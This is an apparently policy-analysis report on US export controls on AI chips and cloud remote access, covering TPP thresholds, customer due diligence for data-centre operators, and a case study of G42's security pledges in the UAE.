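Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A customer exceeds the limit of 12 million TPP with the 758th chip, because 12 million ÷ 15,832 = 757.96. TPP doesn't use the doubled speed often printed in Nvidia's brochures, which assumes that half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros and the chip can skip them.

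The newer B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, so 334 of these chips exceed the limit. The TPP is the same at 4-bit precision because the chip is twice as fast but each operation counts for half as much.

Precision does matter for the B300. Its TPP of 54,000 comes from 13,500 trillion operations a second at 4 bits. At 8 bits it is about as fast as the B200, but BIS uses whichever precision gives the highest TPP. A customer with 300 B200s has 10.8 million TPP. If the operator replaces them with 300 B300s, the total rises to 16.2 million and crosses the limit, although the customer may gain little for training, which mostly uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

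National Law Review has worked out the equivalents for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP of one unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This limit is low compared with earlier rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 95 servers with eight H100s each would exceed the new limit and need only about one megawatt.

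A customer can stay under the limit and still do serious work. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A customer with 757 H100s, one below the limit, could use that many chip-hours in about five months. The limit restricts how much capacity a customer can use at once, but not how long the customer can keep it. A Chinese company that rents 3,000 H100s for a week is therefore far over the limit with about 500,000 chip-hours, while one that rents 757 for a year stays under it with 6.6 million.

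Lawyers also describe the count differently. Katten refers to the capacity provided to "a" covered company and recommends a running total for each customer group. WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, which suggests a single total for all of them. On that reading, eight unrelated Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each would have a combined total of 12.7 million, putting the site over the limit. Until BIS clarifies which total applies, a careful operator will keep both.

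### Checking a customer

Suppose a fictional company, Meranti, asks to rent 400 H100s in Johor. It has 60 employees in Singapore and sells software to freight companies. The operator has to find out who owns it, whether the order makes sense, and how much capacity the whole group already has.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend collecting the customer's legal name, registration number and address, the names of its directors and main shareholders, and the shareholdings of everyone up the chain to the final owners. The operator then screens these names against the Entity List and the other American blacklists. The Singapore register lists Meranti's owner as a holding company in the British Virgin Islands. That company may itself belong to a group in Shenzhen, in which case Meranti is covered, so the operator should ask for the holding company's own share register and for any agreement that lets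 someone else appoint directors. Holland & Knight read the rule's note on customer checks as requiring attention to control as well as ownership, so the operator should look more closely at a Chinese investor with 30 per cent of the shares and a veto over the budget.

Next, the operator should check the declared use. Meranti says it will adapt an existing language model to read shipping documents. That fits its business, but 400 chips is a lot for the job, so the operator should ask for a work plan. Avellar and Grunewald rate this kind of cross-check low in effectiveness, and a competent front company will have prepared a plausible answer. But asking takes almost no effort, and a vague answer is a reason to look harder at the ownership.

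The operator then adds up what the group rents across its linked sites.

| Account | Chips | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Meranti, Johor | 400 H100s | 6.33 million |
| Meranti, Bangkok | 120 B200s | 4.32 million |
| Sister company, Johor | 100 H100s | 1.58 million |
| Total | 620 chips | 12.24 million |

None of the three accounts looks alarming on its own, but together they exceed the limit if their parent company is in Shenzhen. A sales team in Bangkok that cannot see the Johor accounts would miss this, so somebody has to keep a single list of customers grouped by ultimate parent company.

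If Meranti refuses to name its owners, the operator cannot vouch for it to the supplier, and the supplier's next shipment may then need a licence. A refusal does not prove anything, since family investors often want privacy, and a lawyer's certificate or a confidential look at the register may satisfy both sides. The operator should set a date for an answer, hold back new capacity in the meantime and record what it asked. Avellar and Grunewald warn against "self-blinding", in which a company tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips.

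A contract should let the operator act on what it finds. Katten recommends a ban on restricted use and resale, a statement from the customer about any model training, and rights to audit, suspend and terminate. The operator needs these terms in place before the customer moves in, because a customer with something to hide will not agree to them later.

### Measuring what a customer has used

Ownership checks depend largely on documents that the customer supplies. Usage records come from the operator's own machines and are harder for the customer to falsify. The amount of calculation a customer has done is approximately:

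peak rate × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips actually achieved. Suppose Meranti runs its 400 H100s in Johor for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. At 16-bit precision an H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion operations a second, and 40 per cent is a reasonable utilisation for a well-run training job. The total is:

989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 × 400 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

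The operator can compare this with the declared job. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. If Meranti is adapting a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens of shipping documents, it needs 6 × 8 billion × 2 billion, or about 10²⁰ operations. It has used over 12,000 times as many, enough to train a model of the same size from scratch on about 26 trillion tokens.

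There may be an innocent reason for the gap, such as hundreds of failed experiments or a second product that Meranti forgot to mention. But no error in the assumptions could explain a gap of that size. The estimate doubles if the job used 8-bit arithmetic and halves if utilisation was 20 per cent. The usual mistake is to rely on the "GPU utilisation" figure in monitoring software, which often records only the share of time the chip was active. A chip can show 100 per cent while calculating at a third of its peak rate.

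The same records can expose a customer who was never invoiced. A site with 5,000 chips has 3.6 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If invoices account for 2.7 million and idle time and repairs for another 300,000, then 600,000 are unexplained. That is equivalent to 833 chips running all month for an uninvoiced customer. If the chips are H100s, their combined TPP is 13.2 million. An outside auditor could do this calculation without learning anything about the customers' work, but would need a reliable count of the chips and would have to take the idle time from machine logs instead of the operator's summary.

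### How a barred user can stay hidden

A front company passes the ownership check if it has clean papers and a local director who holds the shares for somebody else. Avellar and Grunewald note that automated screening services may miss a sophisticated buyer if their records are incomplete or outdated. Sometimes the operator does not want to know who the real customer is. According to Mint, the data centre in the Malaysian rental asked for a local company on the contract when Nvidia and its vendors began auditing end users more strictly. If the 300 servers held H100s, the rental came to about 38 million TPP, more than three times the present limit.

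An operator that wants to know who uses its chips can look for signs that a front company finds hard to disguise. Someone else may pay the front company's bills. Its staff may be too few or too junior to use the chips it rents, and the engineers who call for technical support may work for another firm.

It is harder to tell who uses resold capacity. A provider may rent 1,000 H100s to a Thai reseller, which rents 800 of them to a company in Hangzhou. Those 800 chips count towards the limit because it covers indirect access, but the provider's records list only the Thai company. If the reseller claims to serve 200 small businesses while 800 chips run what looks like a single job for six weeks, the provider has reason to ask for the reseller's customer list. It is better to require the list from the start and make the reseller impose the same terms on its customers.

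Nobody in the market is well placed to notice a customer that splits its orders between providers. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers has 33 million TPP in all, but each provider sees only 11 million and may honestly report a total under the limit. If the company connects the three clusters to work as one, they might count as linked data centres, but no single provider would know. Training one large model across three distant sites is slow and difficult, so the arrangement is much better suited to running separate experiments or serving a finished model to users.

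BIS could find split orders if every provider reported its large customers by ultimate parent, because officials could then add up each parent's total. The new monthly reports do not make this possible, because they cover chips shipped to American-owned recipients and not the capacity those recipients rent out. The accredited auditors that Avellar and Grunewald propose could also confirm that exporters have checked their customers, but the two researchers concede that an exporter that wanted to avoid scrutiny could fail to report that a customer had crossed the threshold. They suggest that BIS automatically compare the reports with shipment records, which would catch a missing report on a data centre that bought chips but not one on a customer that only rented them.

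### Monitoring and confidentiality

An operator can apply the 12 million limit without looking at anyone's work, because it only needs to know who the customer is and how many chips the customer has, which its contracts and allocation records already show. Power and network traffic readings also give a rough idea of what the chips are doing. Training tends to keep a whole cluster busy day and night, while chatbot use rises and falls with users' waking hours.

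Some of the rule's distinctions need more than that. From outside, an operator can hardly tell whether a recommender system is the only thing running on a ByteDance cluster, or whether a Singaporean customer is training its model for a firm in Beijing. Reading the customer's code and data might reveal this, but it would also expose trade secrets and personal records, and could break the privacy law of the country where the data came from. Many customers encrypt their work so that the operator cannot read it, and a bank or hospital would probably leave a provider that insisted on access. Large cloud companies often build AI models themselves, so their customers also have commercial reasons to keep their code and data private.

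A small neocloud may have a similar worry about its suppliers. To satisfy BIS, a server builder or Nvidia now has to learn something about its customers' customers, and it could use the neocloud's client list to approach those clients directly. Instead of handing over the list, the neocloud could have an independent auditor inspect it and certify to the supplier that the checks took place, although the supplier must still be able to give BIS enough detail.

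There is a strong case for routinely monitoring customers' identity and capacity, because these reveal comparatively little and the limit depends on them. The case for routinely monitoring the content of their work is weak, since many honest customers would lose privacy to expose a few dishonest ones. It is better to check content only when a customer claims an exemption or the figures are inconsistent. Even then, an auditor could examine the job and report only the answer to a single question, such as whether the system generates new content.

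### Whether BIS may regulate a computing service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items. BIS has long refused licences because of what a buyer would do with the goods, and the November rule works the same way for new shipments.

Chips that have already arrived are harder to control. If a Malaysian operator signs a Chinese tenant in 2027, no chip moves and the operator still owns every one. BIS calls this an in-country transfer, which the EAR define as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. That definition supports BIS's position, but the operator can reply that it is still the user of its own machines and is selling a service, which is how BIS described cloud computing in 2009. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

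BIS weakened its position by pressing Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that the statute needed changing, according to WilmerHale. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the act would expand BIS's authority to cover remote access by foreign persons to items subject to the EAR. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access, Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports. It has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it is enacted first.

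An agency may support a bill to remove doubt about a power it already has, so the episode does not prove that BIS lacks the authority, though an opponent could still cite it. The administration was also divided. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation.

The control on new shipments will probably survive a legal challenge, but the control on chips already abroad is more doubtful. A court may not decide the matter soon. The 2018 act exempts most of BIS's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so the question may come up only when BIS penalises somebody. Few operators will want to be the test case, since a company that won the right to rent out its old chips would still need BIS's goodwill to buy new ones.

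### Rentals that began before the rule

BIS bases its claim that some earlier rentals were already illegal on the words "for an entity" in its 2023 control. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now interprets those words to cover cases where a Chinese company was the direct or indirect purchaser, or was the sole or main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the control to disclose this voluntarily.

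The 50 per cent test and the 12 million TPP limit can apply to different sites. If a Chinese company uses 300 of the 500 H100s in a small data centre, it has 60 per cent of the computing power but only 4.7 million TPP. On BIS's reading, the older control would apply and the new one would not. If the company uses 2,000 of the 20,000 H100s in a large data centre, it has 10 per cent of the computing power and 31.7 million TPP, so only the new control applies. An operator that checks only the 12 million figure may therefore miss a small site where the older control applies.

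The words "for an entity" are broad enough to support BIS's interpretation, but hardly anyone seems to have read them that way. BIS issued guidance on the requirement in May 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) interpreted it as applying to chips destined for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Avellar and Grunewald wrote that the EAR did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026. A company facing a penalty would argue that BIS had not given it fair warning, and its best evidence would be the advice of 2009 and 2014.

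That defence is weaker for a supplier that knew a Chinese company had ordered or paid for the servers, even if the paperwork named somebody else. Companies with old Chinese contracts have to decide whether to report conduct that may not have been an offence. Katten advises them to speak to a lawyer first.

### Reactions from industry and governments

According to Global News, China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised measures to protect Chinese interests, but gave no details.

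Singapore was more accommodating. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check companies there and said of the country's chips, "we know exactly how they are deployed", according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. The offer of checks is worth more than the assurance, because officials can know which data centre holds a chip without knowing who rents it. The number of chips to check is at least manageable. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only about 1 per cent of the chips are used there, because most go straight from the factory to other countries.

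Local operators have more to lose. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* predicts a two-tier market in which Singaporean firms wait for licences that Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not need. If BIS is slow to grant licences, even an honest local operator may lose customers to an American rival. Washington may see this as an advantage, because it can penalise American companies more easily.

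Nvidia requires its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services, but meeting that limit would not be enough to satisfy BIS. An operator with 10,000 H100s could give 4,900 of them to Chinese customers under Nvidia's terms. Those chips total 77.6 million TPP, more than six times BIS's threshold. Nvidia's limit would, however, keep Chinese customers below the 50 per cent mark in BIS's reading of the older control.

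Singapore and the United States have agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access", and BIS plans to brief industry, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. A data centre that already serves large Chinese customers then has only four weeks to obtain its licence, so it may have to apply before BIS explains how to count those customers' chips.

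## A pledge followed through: G42 and the United Arab Emirates

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has spent three years trying to convince the US government that American technology will not leak from its data centres. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Because of these ties, the Emirati state can help ensure that G42 keeps its promises, but a promise would be very hard to enforce against the state's wishes.

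According to CSIS, American security officials had criticised the ties between G42's portfolio companies and Chinese military and intelligence firms. G42 had also reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, an Emirati firm involved in covert hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists. Yet by July 2026 G42 could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. The evidence it had offered was uneven, and the American decisions did not follow that evidence closely.

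### Chinese shares and Huawei equipment

In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both American and Chinese partners. A G42 representative later told CSIS that the company had sold its stakes in ByteDance, the server maker xFusion and the former Huawei business Honor in November 2023. G42's $10 billion investment arm, 42X Fund, announced in February 2024 that it had disposed of all its investments in China.

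Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. G42's managers no longer gain when ByteDance does well, but their chairman still oversees the company that owns the shares. CSIS concluded that this looked more like a reorganisation than a true divestment, which seems fair. CSIS also noted that a Lunate fund had 27.7 per cent of its money in Alibaba. That is weaker evidence, because the fund buys whatever is in the share index it tracks.

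Even a genuine sale would reveal little about who uses G42's chips, because a Chinese company can rent computing power from a firm that owns no shares in it.

The removal of Huawei equipment has more to do with leaks, since a compromised switch or server could let an outsider into the network. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware, including Huawei's. Another conceded that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value, so the real cost was lower. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42 facilities and watched people remove and discard Huawei equipment.

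As a business partner, Microsoft had an interest in a good result, but it also had reason to check carefully because it planned to run its own cloud service in G42's buildings. Its staff could confirm that equipment was being removed, but confirming that none remained would require an inventory of every device on the network, which G42 has not published.

The pledge also covered only G42. In February 2024, the state-owned telecommunications company e& signed an agreement with Huawei to build energy-efficient networks, which mentioned data centres. As of 2021, e& owned 40 per cent of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds data centres for Microsoft. An assessor would therefore want to know whose equipment carries traffic to and from each data centre. One senior Emirati official told CSIS that the country had to separate from China in an "isolated part of our economy", while another called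 a complete break "anathema".

Washington granted nothing publicly in return for these steps, but they cleared the way for Microsoft.

### Microsoft's investment and the assurance agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft said it had developed the deal in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024).

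The money came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Public descriptions present it as part of the companies' partnership, although its name suggests a treaty. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed reviews Microsoft’s plans* describes the two governments as having been consulted but does not call them signatories. UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the agreement's standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI as binding. Neither account gives the terms, the penalty for a breach or the name of anyone who may inspect.

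Semafor, cited by CSIS, reported that the Microsoft deal forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance. G42 must also get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or with armed forces. Microsoft is therefore best placed to enforce the deal. It has a seat on G42's board and its own staff in the data centres, but it also has $1.5 billion at stake and would lose by exposing its partner. Contractors that work for the US Defense Department provided a more independent check by auditing the Microsoft-operated sites for weaknesses that China could exploit, but their findings are not public.

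The American government reportedly approved chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the Emirates in late 2024. Microsoft credits its licences largely to its work to meet cybersecurity and national security conditions. Updated licences in September 2025 let it ship more Nvidia chips, including the much newer GB300, equivalent to 60,400 A100s, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft unveils US$15.2bil AI investments in UAE* (2025). If Microsoft converted by total processing performance, that is about 5,600 GB300s. G42 obtained some licences of its own under the Biden administration, but under Microsoft's licences an American company would hold the chips and be responsible for them.

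### What the CSIS visitors could see

In October 2024 a group of American scholars travelled to the Emirates, and the four who wrote the CSIS study toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 and Microsoft representatives told them that its security matched normal American commercial standards. The controls included more than 100 from NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security and privacy measures. The four scholars thought the claim plausible and found nothing to contradict it, but wrote that they could not fully verify it.

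The Emirati government paid travel and accommodation costs for some members of the group, and its embassy suggested some of the meetings. RAND paid for its own participants' travel, and the Emirati government had no say in the text. The study discloses all this and is sceptical of G42 in places, so the funding is not a strong reason to discount it.

A hosted tour provides limited evidence. Visitors can confirm that a building exists and is roughly the size its owner claims. They can see guards, locked doors, cameras and the makers' names on equipment, and they can question staff separately to check whether the answers agree. This rules out only the worst cases, where a site has problems so serious that it could not give a convincing tour.

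A tour cannot show who logged in last month, who owns the customers, or whether the guards are as strict on an ordinary night. It also reveals nothing about buildings the visitors did not enter. Khazna reportedly had 360 megawatts of capacity in 24 data centres at the time, and the site the visitors saw was equal to about 6 per cent of that. For the tour to count as an inspection, they would have had to choose the building themselves, pick servers at random and compare the customer list with usage records.

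The visitors may have learned more from a G42 executive's complaint that compliance had made the company's costs too high and that it was losing customers to rivals with looser controls. Those costs make the pledge more believable, though the executive had a motive for mentioning them, since G42 wanted Washington to impose the same requirements on everybody.

### The Regulated Technology Environment

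G42's name for its security system is the Regulated Technology Environment. The company's February 2026 announcement, by G42, lists four main parts:

- Access controls limit who can reach the servers and who can log in to them.
- Personnel screening decides which staff receive that access.
- Monitoring and logging record what people and machines do.
- Segregation keeps the regulated chips apart from other systems.

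Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes the security measures at G42's data centres. The computing equipment is physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems, so an intruder who takes over a cooling controller should not be able to reach the servers through it. The data centres encrypt data to FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for encryption products. G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the sites. Its monitoring can detect changes in computing load that might mean a customer is building a very large AI model.

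That last feature could help expose a barred user, if somebody acts on the alert. The ban on Chinese staff would help less, because it does not cover a foreign company that rents the chips for a Chinese one. G42 also told CSIS that it makes enhanced checks on customers, especially those that train the most advanced models.

It is less clear who approved the system. In a November 2025 statement, reproduced in *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, G42 described it as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines but did not name the approving official. Three months later, G42 wrote that it had developed the system in close coordination with both governments and under their guidance, which could mean anything from a few meetings to a full inspection.

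The best public confirmation came from the US State Department in April 2026. After a meeting between the two governments, it acknowledged G42's progress in building its "already operational" environment, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). American officials had evidently seen enough to say the system was running, but they published no test results. The public descriptions include no examples of a rejected customer, refused entry or timed drill. By the standards of a readiness assessment, most of the evidence available to outsiders is still documentation rather than demonstrated performance.

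### The approvals of October and November 2025

In May 2025, the US and UAE governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation that included a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* promised that the data centre would meet "robust US security standards" but did not identify them. A joint working group was to monitor progress.

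In October the United States approved chip exports to the Emirates for American companies such as Oracle, but initially not for G42. The approval came after the Emirati government agreed to make matching investments in the United States. A spokesperson insisted that G42's security exceeded licence conditions, but Semafor observed that the company had few improvements left to offer because its protocols already met industry standards.

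In November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 GB300s, or the equivalent, to each of G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. If each GB300 counts as one processor, each company's full allotment is about 486 racks of 72 processors, with roughly six times the computing power that Microsoft's September licences added. The allotment would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year.

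No public evidence suggests that G42's security improved much between October and November. Just Security cites reports that the Commerce Department authorised the sales only after pressing the Emirates to honour its investment pledges. Humain received the same allowance as G42, although far less was known about its controls. It may have given officials private guarantees. Even so, the size of an approval is not a reliable measure of how secure the buyer is.

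The approval came with unpublished security and reporting requirements. Delivery was slow. The Emirati ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of chips had arrived but did not say how many.

### What works of the "common operating picture"

On 23 February 2026 G42 announced a more ambitious system, a "common operating picture" that would continuously verify where American chips are, who controls them and what authorised use they serve. G42 also plans to track the work on its clusters cryptographically, down to individual tokens.

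Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before a House committee the next day. Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* quotes him as saying that G42 had "agreed to build" a picture that "could allow" American policymakers total transparency. Helberg also called it a voluntary pilot, so G42 could presumably abandon it without breaking any rule.

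Descriptions of the system's progress have not moved in a straight line.

| Date | Source | How the source described the system |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | G42 | Chip licensing "builds on" it |
| February 2026 | G42 | An "intent to develop and implement" it |
| April 2026 | US State Department | G42 and American partners are "exploring" it |
| After July 2026 | UAE Embassy | G42 is "piloting" it |

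The November wording may have referred to a shared understanding between the governments rather than to software. On the most favourable reading, the system had reached a trial by the second half of 2026. The embassy does not give the number of chips in the trial, its start date or its results. The Regulated Technology Environment appears to work in some form, but the live picture for American officials remains unproven.

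It is also unclear who would see the data. Helberg spoke of policymakers, but the embassy refers to "US partners", which could mean Microsoft or OpenAI. If BIS received the data, it could impose a penalty, while a commercial partner might prefer to settle the matter quietly.

If G42's system cryptographically signed each record when it was made, an auditor could detect later changes. But a valid signature on the records of an account called "Meranti" would not reveal that a company in Shenzhen owns Meranti. There would also be a lot to review. If 35,000 chips each produced 1,000 tokens a second, the cluster would generate about three trillion tokens a day. Officials would therefore depend on automatic summaries, and would need to know how G42 had programmed the software that produced them.

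G42's promise of transparency to Washington is in tension with its promise to keep customers' data private. Its cloud division, Core42, sells encrypted "sovereign" computing to governments and regulated industries. G42 executives told CSIS that foreign governments might use their laws to obtain data from this service but would not be able to read it. G42 could reconcile the two promises by showing Washington who its customers are and how much computing they use, while keeping the content private. That would be well short of total transparency but enough to catch most forbidden rentals.

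### The rule of July 2026

BIS changed the Emirates' status under the EAR on 10 July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, removes the country from two lists that BIS uses for chemical, biological and missile concerns. It also adds the country to Country Group A:5, which contains the United States' closest export-control partners.

Membership of A:5 would normally have ended most of the licence requirements for AI chips. BIS prevented this by naming the Emirates in the chip rules, so exporters still need a licence unless the recipient and "all end users" are on an approved list. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that this preserves the earlier requirement.

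| Recipient in the Emirates | Licence for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed |
| G42 and Core42 | Not needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | Not needed; no end date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company | Needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
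| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Needed |

The licence requirement also covers transfers within the country. If G42 wanted to sell 1,000 chips to a state-owned oil company, the sale would first need a licence, because government ownership does not put a company on the list. It is less clear whether a customer who only rents G42's chips counts as an "end user". If so, G42 could serve only approved customers with chips it bought under the exemption. BIS's older advice treated the rental of computing power as a service, which suggests that renters are not end users, but a supplier should ask BIS before relying on either reading.

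Other companies can apply for approval. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not set a security standard for the building.

### The April 2027 deadline

BIS's introduction to the rule states that G42 and Core42 must apply again if they fail to become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. But the binding text, a note to the approved list, says only that their authorisation expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and does not mention nationality. Even if G42 became a U.S. company before then, it would be wise to get BIS's written confirmation that its approval would continue.

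BIS has not defined "US company", as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out. Export-control specialists quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such a clause. G42 might satisfy it by registering in Delaware, which would change very little, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares. Bloomberg reported in September that the company had held exploratory talks about a majority sale. G42 could also place its sensitive operations under a separate, American-controlled board.

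American ownership would give US authorities more people and assets to penalise. It would also make G42 less attractive to foreign ministries and other customers that want to keep their files beyond Washington's reach, because American law enforcement can use a warrant to obtain data that an American company holds abroad. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" the appeal of sovereign AI data centres.

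G42 has not publicly promised to make the change. In a statement to EnterpriseAM, it emphasised its existing American shareholders and partnerships. But Just Security cites reports that Emirati officials promised that American investors would own most of G42. The deadline is four months away, and neither side has explained what would meet it.

### Did the earlier security conditions lapse?

In July, Just Security argued that G42 could now buy chips without the security conditions that the Commerce Department had attached to earlier shipments. It said the limits on Chinese remote access had also disappeared, because they were in licences that no longer applied.

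Their phrase "near-unfettered access" describes G42 fairly accurately, but not the whole country, since most Emirati companies still need a licence. G42's entry on the approved list does not require it to use the Regulated Technology Environment, report its stock or admit inspectors. The rule does not explicitly cancel the conditions on G42's earlier licences, but such conditions generally end once an item no longer needs a licence. The November 2025 conditions have therefore probably lapsed, unless an unpublished agreement preserves them.

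The critics' point about remote access needs more qualification. BIS said in July that approval does not override the EAR's controls on particular end uses and end users, so G42 still could not supply a company on the Entity List or knowingly support a forbidden weapons programme. But as most of the industry understood the law in the summer of 2026, ordinary Chinese companies were largely free to rent G42's chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access closed much of that gap, but it applies only above 12 million TPP. A G42 data centre could still rent 222 B300s to a Chinese company without reaching the limit, whereas a licence condition could have banned such a customer altogether.

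Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, has called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the decision will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). In its response to the rule, G42 wrote that it "remains committed to" maintaining rigorous safeguards. The company may well be keeping every control it had, but it could now legally drop any that were only licence conditions.

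It has a good reason not to do so before April, since BIS can consider its record when deciding whether to renew the approval. A permanent approval would weaken that incentive. BIS could preserve the incentive by writing the main controls and a right to inspect into the renewed approval.

### Washington's reasons and the critics' objections

BIS justified the rule mainly by the value of the alliance. The United States had named the Emirates a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and BIS credited the country with a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, though a government's help in a war is not evidence about who rents its chips. BIS also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It said less about leaks, but it called the country a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and noted that BIS keeps an export control officer there,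 which makes checks easier to arrange.

There is also a competitive argument for supplying the UAE with American technology. Emirati officials told CSIS that they were willing to break with China on AI because they believed American technology was ahead. A Microsoft representative said that Huawei was using Washington's slow approvals to win the Emiratis back. Microsoft officials expected that a country relying on American chips and software would find it expensive to switch. CSIS doubted that the cost would stop a company with G42's resources, and G42 was already designing its cloud to run on chips from several makers.

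Just Security objects that Washington got little for its concession. It found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible change in the UAE's relations with China or Russia. It also expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment, which would greatly increase the number of sites to watch.

Their most serious objection concerns financial ties. They report that before the November 2025 approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. They suggest that these ties may have helped the Emirates, but they offer no proof that the ties changed a decision, and the timing alone doesn't prove it.

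Even if the ties influenced no American official, they could weaken G42's strongest incentive to keep its promises, which is the fear that Washington will cut off its chips. That threat is less credible if the Emiratis believe that the president's family would suffer from a quarrel. Other financial interests weaken it too. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42, and Emirati investors have put money into Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A short-term approval partly counteracts this, because G42 loses its access to chips unless BIS renews it.

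### Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres

G42's pledges cover theft and misuse but not missile attacks. Just Security reports that data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain were among the first targets of Iran's retaliation for American and Israeli strikes in 2026. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down in July, when Iranian missiles again hit its data centres in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also released a video threatening the Stargate campus, the large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi.

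Repairs after a strike create the same opportunities for leaks as repairs after sabotage. The operator may move working servers to another building, and the chips lose contact with any location check. A dishonest operator could also report 400 chips as destroyed when only 300 were, then sell the other 100. BIS could reduce this risk by requiring operators to keep a copy of the inventory outside the region and to let an inspector match serial numbers to the wreckage.

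The war may also weaken the commercial incentive behind the pledges. A Just Security analysis assumed a six-month construction delay, a 10 per cent rise in building costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of capital spending a year, and found that a data centre in the Emirates would probably earn less than one in the United States. If G42 expected fewer new projects at home, it would have less future supply to lose by breaking its pledges. But satellite images suggest that work on the Stargate campus has continued so far.

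### G42's promises and the public evidence

The table covers what was public in early December 2026. Officials may have better evidence that they have not released.

| Promise | Public evidence | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Give up Chinese holdings | G42 no longer holds them, by its own account; they reportedly went to another company that its chairman oversees | Journalists |
| Remove Huawei equipment | Microsoft staff watched the removal; no public inventory of what was left | Microsoft, which had a commercial interest |
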